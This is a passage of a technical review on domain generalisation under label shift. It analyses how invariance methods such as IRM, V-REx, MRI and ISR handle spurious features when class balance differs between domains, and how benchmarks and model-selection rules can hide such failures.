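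None of these experiments included a planted spurious feature, and the weighted match can miss one. Suppose A is the source and the two-bit test domain, with equal classes and reversed colour, is the target. With the correct weights, half of A's examples have the positive colour, as do half of the target's. A representation that uses only colour therefore matches perfectly, even though the link between colour and class is reversed. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that a weighted match implies conditional invariance if the classes occupy separate regions of the feature space, and they derived a bound on the within-class mismatch for noisier cases. For colour in this example, the bound is 2.8, which is uninformative because the mismatch can never exceed 1.

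In domain generalisation, every training domain has labels, so a method can compare each class directly across domains and detect that colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another.

### MRI: equal average outputs

Comparing whole distributions is difficult for high-dimensional features, so some methods compare only averages. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, derive a condition called MRI by reversing the roles of prediction and label in IRM. With squared loss, IRM fixes the average label for each output. MRI fixes the average output for each label:

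$$\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)\mid Y=y]\ \text{ is the same in every domain } e,\ \text{for each label } y$$

Under label shift, this full condition works well in the two-bit example. Let $u$ be the increase in the model's output when colour changes from negative to positive and shape is positive, and let $v$ be the increase when shape is negative. Going from B to A changes the average output by $0.025\,(3u+v)$ among positives and by $-0.025\,(u+3v)$ among negatives. The condition requires both changes to be zero, which happens only if $u=v=0$, so the model must ignore colour whatever the class balance. Minimising the pooled risk under this condition gives the ideal shape logits of $\pm\log3$ and a test accuracy of 75%.

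However, Huh and Baidya's practical method, MRI-v1, compares only one number per domain. With labels of +1 and −1, it penalises differences in

$$\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)\,Y]=\pi_e m_{1,e}-(1-\pi_e)\,m_{0,e}$$

where $m_{1,e}$ and $m_{0,e}$ are the average outputs for positives and negatives. The class balance is back in the formula, and with it the problem. In A and B, ERM's predictor has values of 1.785 and 1.792, so it already comes very close to satisfying the constraint. With equal classes in both domains, ERM's values would be 1.94 and 1.59, a gap the penalty could detect. A colour-only predictor with logits of about 1.55 and −1.99 satisfies the constraint exactly. Its risk is 0.42, compared with 0.56 for shape, so the MRI-v1 objective prefers it at every penalty weight.

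Huh and Baidya prove that, for linear predictors, MRI-v1 removes all spurious features if there are more training domains than spurious dimensions and the domains are sufficiently varied. The proof assumes that the class balance and the distribution of the stable features are the same in every domain, and that the predictor has no constant term. With equal classes, a constant makes no difference to $\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)\,Y]$. Under label shift, it adds 0.8 times its value in A and subtracts the same amount in B. A constant of −1/8 times the weight on colour therefore cancels the change in colour's reliability, so the colour-only predictor passes. Subtracting the average output first, as the covariance penalty ICorr does, would prevent this cancellation in A and B.

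All of their synthetic experiments have equal class balances. On ordinary Colored MNIST, with a fixed penalty weight, test accuracy was 10% for ERM, 23% for IRMv1 and 63% for MRI-v1. They then switched to an augmented Lagrangian method, which keeps a running total of the remaining violation and corrects for it. This raised IRMv1 to 66% and MRI-v1 to 65%, so most of the initial gap between them came from the optimiser.

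They also argue that accuracy alone can hide reliance on a spurious feature. In a version where shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, IRMv1 and MRI-v1 reached 91% and 90% accuracy with the better optimiser, but their test risks were 0.47 and 0.29, compared with 0.24 for a model trained with no correlation between colour and label. On two collections of natural photographs, MRI-v1 was three to four percentage points less accurate than ERM.

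### Removing the directions that change

Invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR) uses within-class statistics to find the spurious features and remove them before it trains a classifier. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, assume that the input is a linear mixture of stable features $s$ and spurious features $c$:

$$x=Gs+Hc$$

The matrices $G$ and $H$ are unknown but the same in every domain, and together they form an invertible matrix. Within each class, both kinds of feature are Gaussian. Among the positives, $s$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every domain, while $c$ has mean $\nu_e$ and variance $\tau_e^2$, which depend on the domain.

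The version named ISR-Mean calculates the average input among the positives in each domain. For two domains, the difference between these averages is

$$(G\mu+H\nu_A)-(G\mu+H\nu_B)=H(\nu_A-\nu_B)$$

The stable features cancel, so the difference points along a spurious direction. With more domains, principal component analysis finds all the directions in which the averages differ. The method then projects the data onto directions orthogonal to these, which removes the spurious features' contribution, and trains an ordinary linear classifier on the result. With $d_s$ spurious dimensions, it needs at least $d_s+1$ domains, because each extra domain adds at most one new direction.

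ISR-Cov compares covariance matrices instead. The stable features cancel again, and the difference is

$$\Sigma_A-\Sigma_B=(\tau_A^2-\tau_B^2)\,HH^{\top}$$

This reveals every spurious direction at once, so two domains are enough if their spurious variances differ. A multi-class version of ISR-Mean pools the directions from $k$ classes and needs only $\lceil d_s/k\rceil+1$ domains. The proofs assume unlimited data. Unlike IRMv1, these methods have no poor local optima, because each step is a matrix decomposition or a convex problem.

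The model assumes one class balance for all domains, but the steps that find the subspace don't use this assumption because they process each class separately. In the two-bit example, with both bits coded as ±1, the average (shape, colour) among positives is (0.5, 0.8) in A and (0.5, 0.6) in B. These averages differ only in colour. The covariance matrices also differ only in the colour entry. Removing the colour direction leaves shape, and ERM on shape alone gives the correct logits. By contrast, the averages over all examples are (0.4, 0.64) in A and (−0.4, −0.48) in B, which differ along a mixture of shape and colour. Removing that mixture would leave a feature weakly correlated with the label, negatively in A and positively in B.

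Some of Wang and colleagues' experiments include unequal class balance, though none compares it with a balanced control. In a synthetic task modelled on cows and camels, one animal makes up 30%, 50% and 70% of the examples in the first three domains. Both ISR methods needed only a few domains to match the best possible predictor, and did much better than IRMv1. The stable features determine the label in this task, so a predictor that uses them still satisfies the exact IRM constraint, and label shift alone may not explain IRMv1's failure.

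In the ISR paper's ten-class version of Colored MNIST, each digit has its own usual colour in training. ISR treats each colour as a domain, so a different digit dominates each domain. When colours were random at test time, applying ISR to an ERM network's features raised average accuracy from 58.2% to 78.5%, and applying it to IRM's features raised it from 73.9% to 82.0%. The best possible model scores about 99%, so much of the dependence on colour remained.

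They also applied ISR to networks trained on Waterbirds, CelebA (blond or dark hair, with gender as the spurious attribute) and MultiNLI (whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the attribute), three benchmarks with natural images or text. The spurious attribute again defines the domains. In Waterbirds, the domains are land and water backgrounds, so a correlation between bird type and background is a difference in class balance between domains. The figures are percentage accuracies on the worst combination of class and attribute.

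| Original training | Dataset | Original | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Waterbirds | 62.9 | 76.1 | 82.5 |
| ERM | CelebA | 46.4 | 55.4 | 79.7 |
| ERM | MultiNLI | 66.0 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| Weighting by group | Waterbirds | 87.7 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Weighting by group | CelebA | 84.4 | 90.1 | 88.8 |
| Weighting by group | MultiNLI | 64.7 | 67.9 | 66.3 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, simple weighting helped more than applying ISR to ERM's features. But weighting requires an attribute label for every training example, while ISR-Mean raised ERM's accuracy on Waterbirds to 73.4% with attribute labels for only 10% of the examples.

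### Generative classifiers

A generative classifier learns the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(X\mid Y)$, and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each label. This seems well suited to label shift, because the class balance is a separate factor that the user can change. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such classifiers for images and text. The image classifier uses a diffusion model trained to remove noise from pictures of a given class. It adds noise to an image and chooses the class for which the model removes the noise most accurately. The text classifier uses a language model trained with a class marker at the start of each passage, and chooses the marker that makes the passage most probable.

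They hypothesise that an ordinary classifier stops learning once a shortcut explains most of the labels, whereas a generative model has to keep learning about the whole input. The table shows percentage accuracy on the worst group, except for Camelyon (tissue images), where accuracy is measured on an unseen hospital. FMoW contains satellite images and CivilComments online comments.

| | ERM | Classes sampled equally | Generative |
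|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 31.6 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 27.5 | 26.1 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative model's gain on Waterbirds is very large, but on CelebA an ordinary network trained with equal class sampling reaches almost the same accuracy. On CivilComments, the generative model's overall accuracy was 79.8%, against 90.6% for ERM. ERM's accuracy on Waterbirds is much lower than in the ISR experiments, partly because Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch and did not use worst-group accuracy to select models.

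These comparisons do not vary the class balance separately from the spurious correlation. In the two-bit example, an ideal generative classifier trained on the pooled data from A and B would learn the exact frequency of each combination of bits within each class. Bayes' rule would then give the same probabilities as ERM, so the classifier would follow colour and be right 10% of the time in the test domain. With unlimited data, modelling the inputs therefore does not by itself protect against a spurious feature. The gains on the benchmarks must come from how the two kinds of network learn from limited data, and it is uncertain how those gains would change with the class balance.

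### Covariate shift, rare classes and unmatched moments

Within-class matching is the wrong requirement if the stable feature is more common in one domain than in another. In the covariate-shift version of the two-bit example, the average shape among positives is 0.93 in A and −0.5 in B, while the average colour is 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B. ISR-Mean would treat a direction close to shape as spurious, remove it and keep mostly colour. Full MRI would also reject any predictor based on shape alone.

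Arjovsky and colleagues raised this objection when they introduced IRM, using the example of digits whose frequencies change between domains. The damage depends on which frequencies change. If one domain has more 0s and another more 4s, but the class proportions stay the same, a representation that records only "0–4" or "5–9" still satisfies conditional invariance. Matching does more damage when the feature that varies is useful evidence. If one hospital sees a larger share of severe cases of a disease than another, signs of severity are distributed differently among the two hospitals' patients. Matching would then discourage a model from using those signs, even though they are the clearest evidence of disease.

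Matching features within each class requires enough examples of every class in every domain. In A, 10% of the negatives have the positive colour, compared with 20% in B. A sample of 1,000 examples from A contains about 100 negatives, so the estimate of A's 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If only 1% of the sample were negative, the standard error would be about 9.5 points, nearly as large as the 10-point difference the method has to detect.

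High-dimensional features make this worse. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, and the network that Wang and colleagues used produces 2,048 features. If the features were independent with unit variance, the error in their mean over 56 examples would typically have a length of about 6, enough to hide a real difference between domains. Wang and colleagues first reduce the number of dimensions for numerical stability, which also limits this noise.

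Methods that compare only averages need less data but miss other changes. Suppose a spurious feature has an average of +1 among positives and −1 among negatives in both domains, with a standard deviation of 1 in A and 3 in B. A linear predictor based on this feature satisfies full MRI, and ISR-Mean would not remove the feature. Yet the feature's sign gives the wrong label 16% of the time in A and 37% in B. ISR-Cov would detect the change in variance. Comparing whole distributions would also detect it, but would not detect a spurious feature like redness in CMNIST+.

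## What balanced benchmarks hide, and results on natural data

Colored MNIST changes only how reliably colour predicts the label between its training domains. To expose the failures of IRMv1 and V-REx, a benchmark would also have to change the class balance, both by itself and together with the reliability of colour. Few published comparisons do this. Even on data where these methods fail, the way researchers choose settings and score models can hide the failure.

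### A test with four conditions

The smallest suitable design combines two class balances with two patterns of colour reliability. Each row below is a separate training set with two domains of equal size. The last three columns show test accuracy on the two-bit task, assuming unlimited data and a very strong penalty. In the test domain, the classes are equally common and colour agrees with the label 10% of the time.

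| Positives in the two domains | Colour agrees with the label | ERM (%) | IRMv1 or V-REx (%) | The same with class reweighting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 85% / 85% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% / 50% | 90% / 80% | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| 90% / 10% | 85% / 85% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% / 10% | 90% / 80% | 10 | 10 | 75 |

When colour is equally reliable in both domains, nothing in the training data marks it as spurious, so a score of 10% does not indicate a flaw in the method. These two rows serve as controls. On a test domain where colour still agrees with the label 85% of the time, every method in the table would score 85% in both rows. A benchmark that changed only the class balance would therefore reveal no problem with either penalty. Nor would one that changed only how reliable colour is, because the failure appears only when both change. Krueger and colleagues always varied the reliability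 of colour in their imbalance experiments, so they lacked the control in which classes are unequal and colour is equally reliable across domains.

That control is still useful for testing other methods. Domain-adversarial training, for example, cannot average more than 60% accuracy on those two domains if it matches their feature distributions perfectly.

A full test would run the unequal rows twice, once with label shift and once with covariate shift in shape, because class reweighting helps under label shift but can do harm under covariate shift. Each training set should contain only two domains, since four domains covering every combination of the two class balances and two colour rates would give IRMv1 enough information to find shape.

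A benchmark that varies class balance also needs to keep domain sizes constant. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* reports a small experiment on three domains with balanced classes but different sizes, at 100, 20 and 4 examples per class. The features of the smallest domain moved towards those of the largest, and the gap between the training domains and the test domain grew. If a benchmark changed class balance by discarding images, domain sizes could change too, and this effect could be mistaken for the effect of label shift.

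The shortcut must also be strong enough to lower ERM's accuracy on shifted data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* includes a version of Colored MNIST in which, with 2,000 training examples, ERM scored 90.0% on the shifted test data, IRM 91.0% and a network trained on greyscale images 93.0%. These scores are above 75%, so this version cannot have the usual 25% label noise. ERM scored only three points below the greyscale network, which leaves little room to see whether an invariance penalty works, let alone whether class balance weakens it.

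### Choosing settings without the test domain

The early Colored MNIST accuracies came from settings tuned on the test domain. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al.) strikes through the results in its table that depended on such tuning.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters. Both had worked on the original IRM paper. They built DomainBed, a software testbed, and trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven datasets under three selection rules. For each dataset they hid one domain at a time and averaged the accuracies on the hidden domains. The results for Colored MNIST were:

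| Data used to choose the settings | ERM (%) | IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain in turn, with training on the others | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 |

With selection on the training domains, Krueger and colleagues later obtained 52.1% for V-REx.

Average scores near 52% can come from failure on one hidden domain and success on the other two, rather than from guessing. When DomainBed hides the domain with reversed colour, a model trained on the other two learns colour and should score about 10%. When it hides either of the others, the training data include the reversed domain, so colour agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled examples. ERM then relies on shape and should score about 75%. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is 53%. IRM's accuracies on the three hidden domains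 in the 2026 rerun follow this pattern and average 52.0%. All three methods probably failed completely on the split that hides the reversed domain, which is the only one that tests for the shortcut.

The leave-one-domain-out rule has a different flaw here. With two training domains, each trial run trains on only one, so IRM and V-REx have no second domain to compare it with while the user is choosing their settings.

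Tuning on the test domain restored much of IRM's advantage, even though Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited each method to 20 settings and did not allow early stopping. IRM's penalty can therefore work, but we cannot tell from the training domains which settings it needs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

On DomainBed's natural images, test-domain tuning gave IRM no such advantage. It scored 77.1% on VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, while ERM scored 77.8%. With selection on the training domains, IRM averaged 66.0% over all seven datasets and ERM 67.0%. The natural-image datasets have no planted shortcut, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz thought that their domains probably differ in how images look but not in how images relate to labels. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025)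 similarly criticises such benchmarks for mainly measuring covariate shift and leaving changes in the probability of the label given the input largely untested. Label shift changes that probability, so similar scores on DomainBed are weak evidence about how IRM and ERM compare under label shift.

### What skewed validation data reward

Unequal class balance makes selection on the training domains harder. Suppose again that the borders of the images in A and B reveal the domain. A model could then answer "positive" for every image from A and "negative" for every image from B. The table compares this rule with the colour and shape rules on equal amounts of validation data from each domain.

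| Rule | All examples (%) | Worst class, domains pooled (%) | Worst class within a domain (%) | Worst pairing of class and colour, domains pooled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain's majority class | 90 | 90 | 0 | 82 |
| Colour | 85 | 81 | 80 | 0 |
| Shape | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Under every criterion in the table, a shortcut scores higher than shape. Checking accuracy for each class within each domain exposes the majority rule but misses the colour rule, while checking each pairing of class and colour misses the majority rule. Shape scores highest only if the validation score is the worst accuracy over all combinations of domain, class and colour. Computing that score requires colour labels, which are available only to someone who already knows what the shortcut is.

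*A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) proposes a criterion that needs no such labels. It adds MMD, a measure of the difference between the domains' features, to the validation loss. Across 12 methods on Colored MNIST, it consistently selected better models than validation accuracy. However, Colored MNIST has balanced classes in every domain. If the MMD term compares overall feature distributions, label shift would make it penalise models for using shape, because positive shapes are more common in A than in B.

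Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets for *Change is Hard*, the largest study of selection rules on natural data. They measured how much accuracy on the worst group, meaning the worst combination of class and attribute, was lost when they chose when to stop training without attribute labels. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy an average of 15.0 percentage points below the best stopping point on six datasets. The gap was 1.8 points when they stopped at the highest worst-class accuracy.

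The benefit depended on the kind of shift. For MIMICNotes, where the task is to predict deaths from clinical notes and the only shift the study lists is class imbalance, the losses were 19.9 and 0.1 points. For MetaShift, which contains pictures of cats and dogs and has a spurious correlation but no class imbalance, they were 1.9 and 1.5 points. Worst-class accuracy thus seems to guard well against neglecting a rare class, but there is little sign that it helps detect a shortcut. The benchmark also included no domains with opposite majorities, where the pooled worst-class score would favour a model that only recognised the domain.

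A penalty may not help even when it is tuned on the test data. In their study of text classification, Grunenwald and colleagues tried four penalty weights and kept the one that was best or nearly best in 31 of 48 settings. When the results of this search were averaged over shortcuts of different strengths, ERM beat all four versions of IRM in every setting where the shortcut came from a hidden common cause. IRM beat ERM on the same kind of shortcut in their main experiments, so its advantage depended on how much the shortcut harmed ERM.

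### Three accuracies from one confusion table

The choice of accuracy measure can hide reliance on colour as well. The best possible predictor for domain A answers "negative" only when both shape and colour are negative. For 10,000 examples from A, its answers are:

| Actual class and colour | Examples | Answered "positive" | Answered "negative" | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive class, positive colour | 8,100 | 8,100 | 0 | 100 |
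| Positive class, negative colour | 900 | 675 | 225 | 75 |
| Negative class, positive colour | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative class, negative colour | 900 | 225 | 675 | 75 |

The model's plain accuracy is 94.5%. Its balanced accuracy is 82.5%, the average of 97.5% for positives and 67.5% for negatives. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%, because it misclassifies every negative example with the positive colour. The shape rule scores 75% on all three measures.

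The four group accuracies are more informative than any single summary because we can use them to predict accuracy on other mixtures of the same groups. If the classes were equal in size and colour agreed with the label 10% of the time, the groups would make up 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the data, in the order of the table, and the predictor's accuracy would be 42.5%. The weakness of this approach is that the rarest group's accuracy has to be estimated from few examples. A sample of 1,000 examples from A would contain only about ten negatives with the positive colour.

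High worst-group accuracy can also come with low precision, the share of a model's answers for a class that are correct. In A, the predictor's precision on "negative" answers is 75%. The shape rule answers "negative" 3,000 times, but only 750 of those examples are negative, so its precision is 25%. *Change is Hard* found the same conflict on natural data, where models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. This could matter in medical diagnosis, where a wrong answer may lead to unnecessary treatment or a missed disease.

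An experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues shows how pooling can reverse a ranking. They inserted one actor's name mostly into positive film reviews and another's mostly into negative ones. They then tested the models on unmodified reviews, reviews with a matching name and reviews with a misleading name. The figures for IRM use the larger of two penalty weights.

| Test reviews | ERM (%) | IRM (%) |
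|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Matching name | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Misleading name | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| All | 73.9 | 70.4 |

ERM is better overall, but IRM depends much less on the names. Grunenwald and colleagues also measured how much accuracy each model loses when names are misleading, averaged over the two classes. They warn that this average can look small when accuracy falls for one class and rises for the other, so the change should be reported separately for each class.

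### Photographs with different class balances

Yang, Wang and Katabi (2022) came closest to a controlled test on realistic images in *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond*. They trained ordinary networks on two visually different collections of digit images and varied how many examples of each digit came from each collection, while keeping the test sets balanced. Accuracy was 90.5% when each collection had equal numbers of every digit. When the same digits were rare in both collections, the network still placed images of the same digit from the two collections close together in its feature space. When different digits were rare in each, the two collections separated in feature space and accuracy was the lowest of the three conditions.

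Yang, Wang and Katabi explain that a network can lower its training loss by recognising the collection, because the collection indicates which digits are likely. The border in A and B offers the same shortcut. Their result shows that a difference in class balance between domains can do harm that class imbalance alone does not explain. The experiment had no planted feature like colour, and the main comparison used ERM, so it does not show how class balance affects an invariance penalty.

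They also adapted five natural benchmarks that already had unequal class balances. The test sets contained equal numbers of examples from every combination of domain and class, and all the domains also appeared in training. TerraInc contains photographs of wild animals from several camera locations, and PACS and DomainNet mix photographs with drawings and other styles. "Balanced retraining" means refitting the final layer on equal numbers of examples per class.

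| Dataset | ERM (%) | IRM (%) | Domain-adversarial (%) | Balanced retraining (%) | BoDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 78.2 |
| PACS | 97.1 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 96.3 | 97.1 |
| OfficeHome | 80.7 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 81.2 | 82.4 |
| TerraInc | 75.3 | 73.3 | 68.7 | 81.6 | 83.0 |
| DomainNet | 58.6 | 57.1 | 55.8 | 60.4 | 61.7 |

BoDA, their own method, draws each example's features towards the average for the same class in other domains and away from the averages for other classes. It also corrects for the number of examples in each combination of domain and class, so that common combinations do not dominate and rare ones move towards common ones. The version in the table also retrains the final layer on balanced data.

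According to Yang, Wang and Katabi, class balance differs most between domains in TerraInc. Domain-adversarial training did worst relative to ERM on that dataset, scoring 6.6 points lower, as one would expect if matching overall distributions conflicts with label shift. IRM scored 2.0 points lower than ERM. This pattern fits the theory but does not establish the cause, because the five datasets also differ in their subjects, number of classes and visual variety.

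TerraInc also shows why natural data rarely separate class balance from a spurious correlation. If a species never appears at a location, the scenery there is evidence against that species, so the difference in class balance between locations is also a correlation between scenery and label. ERM was right 85.6% of the time for combinations of species and location with more than 100 training images, but only 14.4% for combinations with none. IRM did slightly better than ERM on the missing combinations, at 20.1%, but worse on combinations with fewer than 20 images, at 58.3% against 66.1%.

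When the test domain was new, as in ordinary domain generalisation, BoDA raised average accuracy on the five original benchmarks from 63.3% to 65.5%. The gain was again largest on TerraInc, from 46.1% to 50.2%. BoDA matches features within each class as well as correcting for class counts, so these gains do not isolate the effect of class balance. In a more specific comparison on the adapted benchmarks, BoDA was 2.3 points better on average than a version without the correction for class counts.

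*Information Maximization for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Domain Generalization* (2026) treats unequal class balance as a problem in its own right, using training data with few labels. It reports that two existing methods, which assume classes are equally common in every domain, lost substantial accuracy on several tasks when some classes were rare. Part of this loss may come from the rare classes having fewer labelled examples.

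*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) derives a bound on error in a new domain, separating the effect of a change in class frequencies from that of a change in the features within each class. The effect of the change in class frequencies depends on the model's risk for each class, as it does in the two-class risk identity for V-REx.

### Faces, birds and chest X-rays

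Many studies of shortcuts use CelebA, with blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the group sizes, from which the remaining figures follow:

| | Blond (% of all images) | Not blond (% of all images) | Blond within this gender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 14 | 44 | 24 |
| Men | 1 | 41 | 2 |

If gender defines the domains, the class balance differs between them, because 24% of women are blond but only 2% of men are. Women also make up 93% of the blond group and 52% of the rest. Both pairs of percentages come from the same four counts, so weighting the classes equally within each gender would remove both the difference in class balance and the correlation between gender and hair colour. An experiment that treats gender as the domain therefore cannot change one without changing the other.

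*Change is Hard* classifies its datasets by the shifts they contain, which seems to offer a way to avoid the problem. The table shows worst-group accuracy on five of these datasets for models trained and selected without attribute labels.

| Dataset | Spurious correlation | Class imbalance | ERM (%) | Balanced retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Yes | No | 82.1 | 83.1 |
| MIMICNotes | No | Yes | 80.4 | 83.4 |
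| CelebA | Yes | Yes | 57.6 | 69.6 |
| Waterbirds | Yes | Yes | 69.1 | 76.3 |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | Yes | Yes | 50.1 | 61.8 |

ERM does worst, and balanced retraining helps most, on datasets where both shifts are present. This comparison is not a factorial experiment, because the datasets contain different kinds of data and the shifts differ greatly in severity. For example, the smallest group makes up 8.6% of MetaShift but only 0.2% of CXRMultisite.

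"Class imbalance" in this study also means that one class is rare in the whole training set, not that class balance differs between domains. The study measures spurious correlation by the mutual information between attribute and label, which is zero only if class balance is the same for every value of the attribute. Label shift between domains therefore counts as a spurious correlation in this classification if the attribute is the domain.

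In the study's experiments on parts of the network, balancing the data for the final layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets where the main shift was spurious correlation and by 11.9 points on those where it was class imbalance. Balancing the data for the rest of the network lowered it by 0.3 and 0.2 points, respectively. ERM had apparently learned good enough features on these datasets, and much of the error came from how the final layer combined them. A researcher who finds that an invariance penalty helps on such data should check whether retraining the final layer on balanced data would help as much.

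*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) uses Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST to test a method that also has unlabelled data from the new domain. The experiments focus on scarce data from that domain and on spurious correlations, and do not vary class balance separately. The method assumes that the label probabilities in the new domain are a mixture of those in the training domains. This assumption fails for A and B when colour is reversed in the test domain. When shape and colour are both positive, the label is positive with probability 0.996 in A, 0.571 in B and 0.25 in the test domain, and no mixture of A and B can give 0.25.

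### Biographies with known professions and genders

To separate the two changes, researchers need a dataset in which they can vary the domain, label and shortcut independently. Grunenwald and colleagues came close with Bias in Bios, a collection of 397,000 biographies labelled by profession and gender. They paired male-dominated professions with female-dominated ones. Gender matched the typical pattern for the profession 99% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, and they reversed the pattern at test time. They also added 25% label noise.

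Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. The gain was larger for the five pairs with the most similar biographies (28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five with the least similar (58.4% to 85.3%). For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1% but was still wrong more than half the time.

This is good evidence that IRM can reduce reliance on a shortcut that occurs naturally in text, although the researchers set the shortcut's strength by resampling. The experiment varies the share of each gender within a profession but does not test the effect of changing the share of each profession, so it provides no evidence about label shift. The researchers' main experiments do not test label shift either, because they kept class proportions fixed.

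The same biographies could supply the missing conditions, but only for common professions. The smallest training domains had 1,000 examples. With a 90/10 class balance, 100 of those would belong to the rarer profession. If gender matched the typical pattern in 99% of them, only one would contradict the shortcut.
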